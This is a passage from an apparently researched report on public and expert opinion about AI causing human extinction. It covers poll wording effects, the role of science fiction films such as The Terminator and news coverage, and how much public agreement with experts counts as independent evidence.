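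- 61% thought it would probably keep improving but never surpass human intelligence.
- 60% thought it would probably help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change.
- 53% thought it would probably destroy humanity.

Someone could consistently believe that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will destroy humanity, because a machine less intelligent than humans could do so if someone put it in charge of nuclear weapons. It is much harder to reconcile the first belief with the prediction that AI will become too intelligent to control. Yet 61% and 63% of respondents called these two predictions likely, so at least 24% must have called both likely. A few may have meant that each had a fair chance, but it's more plausible that they judged each prediction separately and didn't compare their answers.

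Another inconsistency is that, in YouGov's previous question, 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity as a whole, six points fewer than the share who thought it would probably destroy humanity. That question let people answer "not sure", and 13% did. The table of predictions shows no such option, so people without an opinion had to choose a side or skip the question.

That may help to explain why 53% thought destruction likely in this survey and only 27% thought extinction likely in The Argument's poll about seven months later. Opinion probably did not change that much in between, because the share concerned on YouGov's regular extinction question was 43% in June 2025 and 45% the following spring.

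However, people's opinions of AI are fairly consistent over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their answers about AI's expected impact on the United States was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to each other, and a correlation near 0 would be expected if they had made up their answers each time. The correlation for how often they used AI, which is a matter of fact, was 0.66.

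This is evidence against the idea that people make up all their opinions about AI during the interview. But the 0.64 figure excludes about 150 people, apparently because they were unsure at least once, and they probably had the weakest opinions. The centre also did not ask about extinction, and answers about that may well be less stable than answers about AI's general impact.

### How a question can help to create its answer

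Elsey and Moss objected in 2023 that "concerned" can mean thinking that something is likely or that it would be terrible. In YouGov's revised poll of April 2023, people rated the same causes of extinction both ways.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
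| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The share of people who thought an act of God likely was 20 percentage points higher than the share concerned about one, perhaps because some believers welcome the end of the world or see no point in worrying about it. For AI, the two shares were almost the same. People may have treated the two questions as one, or those who overestimated the probability may have offset those who were horrified by something they thought unlikely. Only comparing each person's answers to both questions could show which.

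People also express more concern about extinction from a named cause than about extinction in general. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Concern about extinction from AI was only three points higher than concern about extinction in general, which could be due to chance, but the gap was 23 points for both nuclear weapons and world war.

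A vaguer word in a poll question can lower reported concern. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Nuclear weapons are a technology, and 66% had been concerned about them in 2023. Unless fear of nuclear war had fallen sharply in three years, most respondents did not think of bombs when they saw the word "technology". The survey was about technology in everyday life, so they were probably thinking of phones and computers. Respondents seem to react to whatever a word brings to mind, and the words "AI" and "end of the human race" bring to mind a story they already know.

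People also tend to agree with statements they have not thought about. In a poll for The Economist at the end of May 2026, YouGov (2026) showed Americans five statements about AI, some supportive and some critical, without naming the speakers. The statements were adapted from comments by Pope Leo XIV and prominent leaders and critics of AI, and majorities agreed with most of them. In the Yahoo survey, too, each prediction was called likely by more than half of respondents, whether it was about curing cancer or destroying humanity. Some of the 53% who expected destruction would probably have accepted almost any confident prediction about AI.

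Advocacy groups commission some of these polls, and the wording of those polls can be more leading. Demand Progress, an American campaign group, published the Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), in which 63% said that AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question gave developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. People who had just read those examples would need to be quite confident to answer no, and only 17% did.

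The Future of Life Institute, which organised the FLI letter, published the Bryson Gillette survey in October 2025. Its announcement, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), presented the results as support for strict rules. Before answering, participants read that many AI researchers believe human-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, that critics warn of "extreme risks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits. The description gave both sides, but even people who had never encountered an expert warning had read one by the time the survey measured their concern.

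Participants then rated six risks as reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called potential extinction a good reason. Between 61% and 66% said the same of each of the other five, including "transformation of human society and values", so people seem to have been reacting to AI in general rather than weighing each danger. Almost a quarter called extinction a bad reason. Some may have meant that it was too unlikely to matter, and others may have been confused by a scale that ran from a very good reason not to do something to a very bad one.

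The wording of a poll question matters at least as much as who pays for the poll. Quinnipiac, which has no cause to promote, got an even higher figure, 73%, when it asked about a threat that AI "could potentially" pose.

### Influence without knowing the source

Someone who has never heard of the CAIS statement may still have got the worry from a friend who had. In an invented example, suppose that 45% of Americans are worried about AI extinction and that one in five, worried or not, has heard of the statement. Then only 9% of Americans are worried and could have got their worry directly from the statement. But if everyone who had heard of it mentioned the danger to two people who had not, 60% of the country would have met the idea, and most of them would not know where it came from. A friend's remark is probably less persuasive than the original, so the example shows only that a little conversation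 can spread an idea to many people who don't know its source.

Warnings about AI often reach people without the name of whoever gave them. Someone who jokes about being polite to a chatbot in case it takes over the world is repeating the idea of an AI takeover, but may never have heard of Geoffrey Hinton. Bryson Gillette found that social media and traditional news were among Americans' main sources of information about AI. Both spread warnings through headlines, clips and sarcastic replies, and people often remember a claim after forgetting who made it.

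One version of the elite-influence claim is that people worry because they trust experts. If so, they must at least know that some experts are worried, even if they can't name one. A poll in which most worried people did not know this would be strong evidence against that version. It would be weaker evidence against the version in which a campaign manufactured the concern, because a campaign can frighten people through rumours that no longer mention any expert. Pollsters should therefore ask people whether they have heard that some AI researchers fear extinction, rather than whether they recognise the name of an open letter.

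High awareness would not settle the question either, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it and remember what they read.

The words people use would be better evidence. The Observatory has hundreds of written answers to an open question, as do Elsey and Moss, but both put "robots" and "artificial intelligence" in the same category. If the warnings had spread second-hand, more people should have started writing about superintelligence or losing control of AI after 2023, because those are the researchers' terms. If the new answers were mostly about killer robots, the researchers would be a less likely source, since people were imagining those long before the first open letter.

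## Does the fear come from science fiction?

Science fiction has probably made the idea of AI destroying humanity familiar to most people, but researchers have found little evidence that it makes the general public afraid. Films and novels may help explain why so many people said they were worried when pollsters first asked in 2014 and 2015, but not why worry has risen and fallen since.

People who blame science fiction think a prompted question reminds respondents of a plot they have known since childhood. Respondents then say they are worried because the story is familiar, even if no scientist or chief executive has ever warned them. On this view, a poll asking the same question in 1990 would also have found plenty of worry.

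### An old story about machines and their makers

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein destroys the mate he is building for his creature because he fears that their children could threaten the human species. Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot". In it, artificial factory workers rebel and kill every human being except one. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 murders most of a spaceship's crew. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military computer system called Skynet takes over the world and tries to wipe out humanity. Later films, including *The Matrix*, reused the idea. Science fiction also has many friendly machines, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*.

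### How many people know the story?

Most Americans have seen at least one film about AI. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) asked 1,021 adults by telephone to name the best one. *I, Robot* came first with 27%, followed by *The Terminator* with 18%, and only about one in five had seen none of the films. Even so, two-thirds considered human intelligence a greater threat to humanity than artificial intelligence, while 30% thought the opposite.

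For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 British adults online to measure how well the public knew such stories. They asked about eight common ideas of what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. For each idea, people said whether they had heard it in the media or in conversation, whether it excited or concerned them, and how likely they thought it was to come true. The table shows the results for the four fears.

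| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people too reliant on machines, which replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Make people prefer AI's company to that of other humans | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Enhance human bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

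The second row, which Cave and colleagues called "Uprising", is the closest to the plot of *The Terminator*. But their wording described something much milder than extinction, since computers could become more powerful than people without killing anyone.

The third row shows that people can find an idea worrying without having heard it before. Only 20% had heard that humans might come to prefer AI's company, but 51% were concerned about it, so many of them must have become concerned while filling in the survey. This weakens the support that the second row seems to give the science fiction explanation, where almost the same share of people had heard the idea as were concerned about it. The better-known dangers did seem more likely to respondents. Familiar stories may therefore make a danger seem more plausible without making it more frightening, but people may also hear more about dangers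 that really are more likely.

Few people mentioned films unprompted. Before showing the eight ideas, the researchers asked people to describe AI as if to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, probably because the question contained its title, and two named *The Terminator*. The mentions of robots could reflect films, but also factory robots or toys.

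American respondents were more likely to mention fiction. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% named science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Only 56 people, or 3%, said that AI would take over or end the world. Many of the people who first thought of a film seem to have been making an association rather than expressing a fear.

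Some pollsters mention science fiction films in their questions. The IT company SQS reminded 2,000 Britons that films and television series show intelligent robots malfunctioning and killing humans, then asked how far away such technology was. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator* reports that 62% thought this future likely or very likely. SQS blamed the result on programmes such as *Westworld*, although its question had reminded people of such programmes.

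### Would people fear AI without *The Terminator*?

ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about autonomous weapons, wondering whether anyone would fear such machines if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can compare countries.

Kelley, Yang and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021). They asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind and grouped the answers. Between 30% and 33% of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and France gave a worried answer, compared with 21% in Brazil, 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India.

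This pattern partly fits the science fiction explanation, because worry was more common in three English-speaking countries where people grow up with Hollywood films. But people in France were just as worried, and English is also an official language in Nigeria and India. South Koreans were the most likely to describe AI as futuristic, a category that could include mentions of robots and science fiction, yet few were worried. Kelley and colleagues suggested that South Koreans knew AI mainly as a convenience in their homes and phones.

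The comparison has other problems. Worried answers included fear of losing jobs and privacy as well as fear of killer robots. The online samples in poorer countries were more urban than the population, and survey companies know that Indian panelists tend to give the answers they think researchers want. Kelley and colleagues also didn't compare how many science fiction films people in each country had watched.

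They did ask where people had learned about AI in the previous 12 months. The top five answers were social media (45%), television reports (42%), films or television shows (40%), articles (32%), and friends and family (31%). "Scientists" and "tech industry leaders" were also on the list but ranked lower, so more people said they had learned about AI from films and shows than from the experts and executives whom critics accuse of spreading the fear. However, some of the television reports and articles must have quoted those experts, and people who learned about AI from a film did not necessarily learn to fear it.

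### Do science fiction fans worry more?

In the Chapman Survey of American Fears, an annual national survey, about 26% of 1,541 respondents had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. People with more exposure to science fiction were more likely to have it. Sex, age, education and income were also related to the fear, but only weakly.

This correlation has several possible explanations. The films may have frightened people, or people who already found robots frightening may have chosen to watch films about them. Some people may also be more anxious in general. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* describes another analysis of the same survey, in which a researcher named McClure found that people who feared robots were also more likely to fear unemployment and suffer from anxiety. Films probably didn't cause all of those worries.

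The American survey of March 2020 seems to show the opposite of the Chapman result. According to the University of Delaware's announcement, 67% of people who often watched science fiction wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. This may be because science fiction fans tend to like technology. When Brewer, who helped run the survey, and colleagues accounted for education, income, interest in technology news and other differences, the link between watching science fiction and supporting AI was no longer statistically significant.

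The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because one measured fear and the other measured support for AI, and a science fiction fan could fear a robot uprising and still support AI.

Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, which makes it easier to separate cause from correlation. People who watched a lot of science fiction in March had not become less favourable towards AI by the autumn than people who didn't, which suggests that science fiction had not turned them against it. Frequent viewers were also no more likely than other people to describe AI as dangerous or out of control when asked for their first thought.

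The one exception was that people who both watched a lot of science fiction and often talked about technology with friends and family became slightly less supportive of AI. Brewer and colleagues had suggested in advance that conversation might bring out frightening examples, or friendly ones.

The two interviews were only six months apart, so the study could miss the influence of films that people may have first seen as children. If *The Terminator* made a lasting impression on someone in 1984, that person's opinion would have been about the same in both interviews. The study is therefore good evidence that watching more science fiction as an adult doesn't make people steadily more hostile to AI, but weaker evidence about the films' initial effect.

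Differences between men and women also fit the theory poorly. In Britain, 48% of men but only 39% of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than people. Cave and colleagues suggested this was because writers had long aimed science fiction at teenage boys. Yet in the American survey, women were less supportive of AI than men. If science fiction were the main reason for hostility to AI, we would expect men to be more hostile.

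### Reminding people of films

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether films affect opinion about weapons that choose their own targets. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including some about killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. The experiment measured the effect of reminding people of films they already knew, not of showing them a film.

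As Young and Carpenter wrote for Good Authority, the reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder made them even more opposed. Because the order of the questions was random, the difference between fans who were reminded and fans who weren't is better evidence of cause than the fans' general opposition. But these fans were a small part of a sample of 1,000, and the question was about weapons rather than extinction.

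Young and Carpenter also varied what they called the weapons. Calling them "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do, didn't significantly change how many people opposed them. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Carpenter concluded that the campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it", although the name did seem to affect how the press covered the campaign. People may not know where their fears come from, so the fact that few mentioned science fiction is only weak evidence that films had no influence.

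Another experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021), gave a national sample of Americans a short text presenting AI either as a source of social progress or as a "Pandora's box", a technology that could get out of control. Some also saw pictures of voice assistants, household robots or menacing AIs from films. People who read about progress supported AI more than people who read about disaster. The pictures by themselves made no difference.

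The combination did matter, however. According to Brewer and colleagues, support was lowest among people who both read the alarming text and saw the menacing film characters. A picture of Skynet's robots may have no effect unless people are also told that the danger is real. That would fit the view that warnings amplify concern and films make the audience more receptive to them.

In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Bo, Marof and Zaremohzzabieh reviewed nine studies published between 2011 and 2023 and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear and anxiety about AI. The two American experiments don't support this for the public as a whole. The effect on devoted fans, and the effect of pictures combined with an alarming text, are closer to what the review describes.

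### Do films make the danger easier to dismiss?

Science fiction could also reduce fear, because people may dismiss AI extinction if it sounds like a film. In May 2014, seven months before his warning on the BBC, Stephen Hawking and fellow scientists began a newspaper article with *Transcendence*, a new film about a superintelligent machine, and asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough.

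A participant in a British health study, *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and thought of it as "a fantasy world". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that popular stories gave the public a polarised view of AI, and that stories about superintelligence could distract from more pressing issues.

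If this reaction were common, it should appear among people who reject extinction warnings. Rethink Priorities looked for it in 2023, after an earlier survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One explanation could contain several reasons.

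| Reason for disagreeing with the CAIS statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it isn't conscious | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

Only about ten people dismissed the danger as science fiction. One of them wrote that people who worried about it "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Far more thought nuclear war, pandemics or climate change mattered more. The CAIS statement made this objection easy to raise by comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics. A statement that mentioned only AI might have led more people to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

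The true share is probably higher than 2.9%. The researchers counted only the reasons people wrote explicitly, so they would have put someone who thought the idea came from a film but wrote only "AI will not cause extinction" under a different reason. Rethink Priorities also acknowledged that people don't always know why they disagree. Separately, the researchers recruited the sample from Prolific and did not adjust it to match the population.

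One respondent who disagreed had written a research paper in 1984, the year *The Terminator* came out, about how AI would destroy humanity. "Here we are 39 years later", the person wrote. The respondent took the prediction's age as a reason for calm. Someone who has heard the same prediction for four decades may reasonably discount it, even though the machines of 2023 were very different from those of 1984.

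### Did the news feed the fear?

People also get stories about AI from the news. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) analysed more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to read each one and judge whether it was optimistic or pessimistic and which hopes or fears it contained.

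In most years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. AI received far more coverage after 2009, but the balance stayed about the same. A reader who formed an opinion of AI from the *Times* over those thirty years should have ended up fairly hopeful.

However, the share of articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. The researchers found only 231 paragraphs about loss of control in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph if just one of the three readers saw the fear in it. When they checked this rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were misclassified. But they found a similar rise in this fear in Reddit comments about AI between 2010 and 2015, so the trend probably wasn't just an error in the *Times* data.

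Much of this late growth came from experts' warnings rather than films. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had co-chaired the panel that held a meeting on the subject. A 2015 article explained why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" were worried. The newspaper linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, well before articles about losing control became more common.

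The public was gloomier about AI than the press. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of news about AI between March and October 2020 presented it as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. Among the people they surveyed, 13% first thought of dangers and 9% of progress. People who often followed technology news were more likely than others to mention dangers and also more likely to mention progress, and they became more favourable to AI over the following six months. Before ChatGPT, reading the news seems to have reassured more people than it frightened. Coverage changed after the warnings of 2023, so these findings are weak evidence about the news since then.

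Cave and colleagues noted that British tabloids often illustrate even harmless stories about AI with the Terminator's metal skeleton. The researchers expected poorer and less educated Britons to have come across the idea that computers might become more powerful than humans in the tabloids, but these groups were less likely than other people to have heard of it.

### Are film-makers elites too?

If the fear came from science fiction, critics who attribute it to the AI industry would be wrong. *The Terminator* appeared 31 years before OpenAI was founded, and Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* decades before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence".

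Even if public concern comes from science fiction, it isn't independent of elites in a broader sense. Screenwriters and studio heads reach huge audiences, and studios make money by frightening them. But studios need people to buy tickets and gain nothing if they still expect a robot uprising afterwards, so films are a poor example of manufactured concern. Film-makers could have influenced the public as much as any chief executive without wanting to persuade anyone.

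The timing of the increase in fear limits how much films can explain. The plot of *The Terminator* was as well known in 2016 as in 2023, yet Britons were more than three times as likely to choose AI as a cause of extinction in 2023. Unprompted mentions of AI in the United States grew about as much after December 2022. Something must have reminded people of the story or convinced them that it might come true, and ChatGPT and the experts' warnings are much more likely to have done so than a film from 1984. Science fiction may still have contributed to the fear, because people understand a warning more easily if they already know the plot.

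The history is also a reason to be cautious about treating public worry as evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone who fears AI because of *The Terminator* hasn't been fooled by the AI industry, but hasn't examined the danger either. AI researchers grew up with the same films, which may explain part of their fear too.

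## If the public and experts agree, is that independent evidence?

Agreement between the public and AI researchers is weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction. It would be strong evidence if the two groups had judged the danger separately and both knew enough to judge it. But some of the public learned the fear from experts, some people in both groups learned it from the same stories, and many poll respondents know very little about AI. The two groups also agree less than they seem to.

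### How closely do they agree?

AI Impacts, the research group that tested written arguments on the public, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the last survey, in October 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and half of those who answered it said 5% or more. Other researchers answered a version about losing control of advanced AI, or one with a 100-year limit.

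In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2022 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% |
| Researchers, 2023 | The same | 5% | 16.2% |
| Researchers, 2022 | Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 20.5% |
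| Researchers, 2023 | The same | 10% | 19.4% |
| Researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| American adults, June 2023 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | about 15% | 26% |

Rethink Priorities thought the public's estimates were not obviously inconsistent with those of researchers. But the public gave a higher figure even though its question covered a narrower event, with an earlier deadline and disempowerment left out. People's answers also varied in ways the median doesn't show. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have said exactly zero.

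Many of these answers were probably not firm opinions. In June, half of adults put the chance of extinction at about 15% or higher. Seven weeks earlier, when Rethink Priorities offered a choice of words instead of asking for a number, an estimated 66% called extinction "not at all likely". If opinion did not change in between, at least 16% of adults would describe a chance of about 15% or more as "not at all likely".

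The researchers' answers were also inconsistent. Their median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice their median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way those advances could cause extinction. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected experts as well as the public.

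Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, researchers had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers considered the risk a concern.

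Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to a question about the long-run effects of such machines. The questions in the table did not require that assumption, and their medians were similar to the 5% that researchers gave for "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to make it. His decision not to take part is a bigger problem. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted responded, and people who reject a survey's premise may be especially likely to ignore the invitation. In the extreme case, if everyone who didn't respond would have answered below 5%, only about 7% or 8% of the whole group would have given 5% or more. To avoid this problem, Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in their invitations, and they found no sign of a large bias when they checked.

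The public and researchers could give the same estimate for different reasons. Of the researchers, 54% thought an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted, pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. A member of the public who gives a pollster the same estimate as a researcher may be imagining an army of robots. When AI Impacts asked the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely.

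Agreement can be stronger evidence when people reach it for different reasons. If one doctor reads a patient's X-ray, another reads the blood test, and both diagnose the same disease, their agreement tells us more than if both had read the same X-ray. But this is true only if the disease affects the results of both tests.

A German comparison shows the same mixture of agreement and disagreement. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts how likely various developments were within ten years. Across 71 developments, the correlation between the two groups' average answers was 0.73, so they mostly agreed on what to expect. But the public thought some developments much more likely than the experts did, including "AI will destroy humanity" and humans losing the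 ability to control AI. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own contacts and by email, so the sample may not represent the field.

### Does it matter where a fear came from?

A true belief can have a foolish origin. In an essay on the influence of fiction, Max Harms, a novelist who works on AI safety, tells the story of the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel featuring atomic bombs, and had treated it as fiction. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as hopeless. According to Harms, Szilard remembered the book and set out to prove Rutherford wrong, and nine years later scientists started the first artificial nuclear chain reaction.

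The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by where the belief in it came from. Anyone who had told Szilard that atomic weapons were impossible because the idea came from a novel would have committed it. Critics of AI extinction warnings also commit it if they conclude that AI is safe because people got their fear from *The Terminator* or Sam Altman.

A more careful argument, called a debunking argument, tries to show that the cause of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. Suppose a woman believes that a room is at 20°C because she read the thermometer on the wall, and then discovers that the thermometer is a painting. The room may still be at 20°C, but she has lost her reason to think so. If a man fears AI only because of a film he saw, his fear is not evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. Nor is it evidence when people dismiss the danger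 only because it sounds like a film.

*Trusting Expert Consensus*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, turns this into a rule that people should discount expert opinions that they could have predicted from information unrelated to whether the claim is true. The rule can apply to the public too. Liberals have become much more worried about AI extinction than conservatives since 2023. Ideology has no obvious bearing on whether AI could kill everyone, so the part of people's worry that depends on their politics deserves little weight.

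A fear that someone learned from experts is harder to debunk, because experts' opinions may well depend on the truth. Most people believe what doctors tell them about their own bodies without seeing the evidence, and they are usually right to. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined when this kind of trust is justified in Goldman (2001), *Experts*. A beginner usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion but can have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. Goldman listed five things a beginner can look at:

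- how well the expert answers opponents' arguments
- whether other experts agree
- what qualifications the expert has
- whether the expert has an interest in the outcome
- how often the expert has been right before

People who worry about AI extinction because of expert warnings can judge those experts partly by their qualifications, their interests and whether other experts agree. Geoffrey Hinton has excellent qualifications, but other experts disagree with him, and some of the people who give warnings run AI companies. To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

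Goldman thought a record of past success might be the best guide to which experts to trust. Ordinary people in 2000 could not check a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in the city on the day will be able to. People can't check an extinction forecast until it is too late to act on it, so they can only check how well researchers predict smaller things. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys estimated when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their estimate moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not known to be good forecasters.

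A belief based on trust in an expert can be reasonable, but it adds nothing to the expert's own evidence. If a patient tells three relatives a doctor's diagnosis and they all believe it, the diagnosis is no more likely to be right. Anyone who treated the patient and relatives as four independent opinions would be counting the doctor's opinion four times.

### When a second believer adds evidence

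Goldman used likelihood ratios to work out when a second opinion adds evidence. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 3 triples the odds that the claim is true, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose two people, X and Y, both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is:

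*(probability that X believes it if it is true ÷ probability that X believes it if it is false) × (probability that Y believes it if it is true and X believes it ÷ probability that Y believes it if it is false and X believes it)*

The first brackets contain the evidence from X alone, and the second contain what Y adds. Goldman imagined a guru with slavish followers. If X is the guru and Y is a follower, Y is certain to believe whatever X believes, true or false, so both probabilities in the second brackets are 1 and Y adds nothing. A thousand such followers would also add nothing. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four just repeated it.

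The second ratio is still 1 even if Y adopts X's opinions only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman called such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman described two ways this can happen. Y may have separate access to the facts, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a different experiment. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections X never considered, and find that they fail. In both cases, Y might have rejected the claim if it had been false.

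*Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates the logic with a garden sprinkler that runs on 10% of nights and, when it is on, makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time. Learning that it is night makes a slippery pavement somewhat more likely, but someone who already knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day. Similarly, if the public's fear came entirely from experts, someone who already knew what the experts thought would learn nothing more about AI from a poll of the public.

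### How much does copying reduce the evidence?

Few people copy experts on everything, so we can also calculate cases between full copying and full independence. Suppose that experts have already judged the risk of extinction to be real. The public copies them with probability *c*. Otherwise it judges alone, and says the risk is real 60% of the time if it is and 40% of the time if it isn't. The last column of the table shows what probability a person should give the risk being real after learning that the public agrees, if they gave it 10% after taking the experts' opinion into account.

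| Probability of copying (*c*) | Public says yes if risk is real | Public says yes if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 11.3% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 94% | 1.02 | 10.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Even if the public copies the experts only half the time and otherwise judges independently, its agreement loses most of its value as evidence. Copying makes the public more likely to agree, but most of that agreement would occur even if the experts were wrong.

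But if the public says no when the experts have said yes, it can't have copied them, so its answer must be its own judgment. The likelihood ratio is then 0.67 (40% ÷ 60%) whether *c* is 0 or 0.9, and the person's estimate should fall from 10% to 6.9%. When the public probably copies, its disagreement is therefore much more informative than its agreement.

The amount of copying is unknown. The experiments with headlines and articles found small effects, and the polls found plenty of worry among people who had heard little about AI, so *c* is probably well below 0.9 for direct copying. Even with a low *c*, though, public agreement is useful evidence only if people can tell a real danger from an imaginary one on their own. If they would say yes 60% of the time when the risk is real and 55% when it isn't, the ratio is only 1.09 with no copying, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

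Polling offers a crude check on whether the public can tell real dangers from imaginary ones. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 66% of Americans were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, 46% that AI would, and 25% that an alien invasion would. If nuclear weapons stand for real dangers and aliens for imaginary ones, people were about 2.6 times as likely to be concerned about the real danger, which suggests that public concern has some connection to reality. But people know from history what nuclear weapons can do, whereas the danger of a future AI system depends on technical facts that few of them have had a reason to learn.

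However, whether AI causes a catastrophe will depend partly on how competing companies and governments behave, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's future. An ordinary person's experience of employers and politicians may be as good a guide here as a researcher's. Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own.

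### A thousand people who count as five

The calculation above treated the public as one person who says yes or no. A poll of a thousand or more people provides less evidence than the same number of independent opinions would, because people in the same country watch the same news, and if the news is wrong, many of them will be wrong together.

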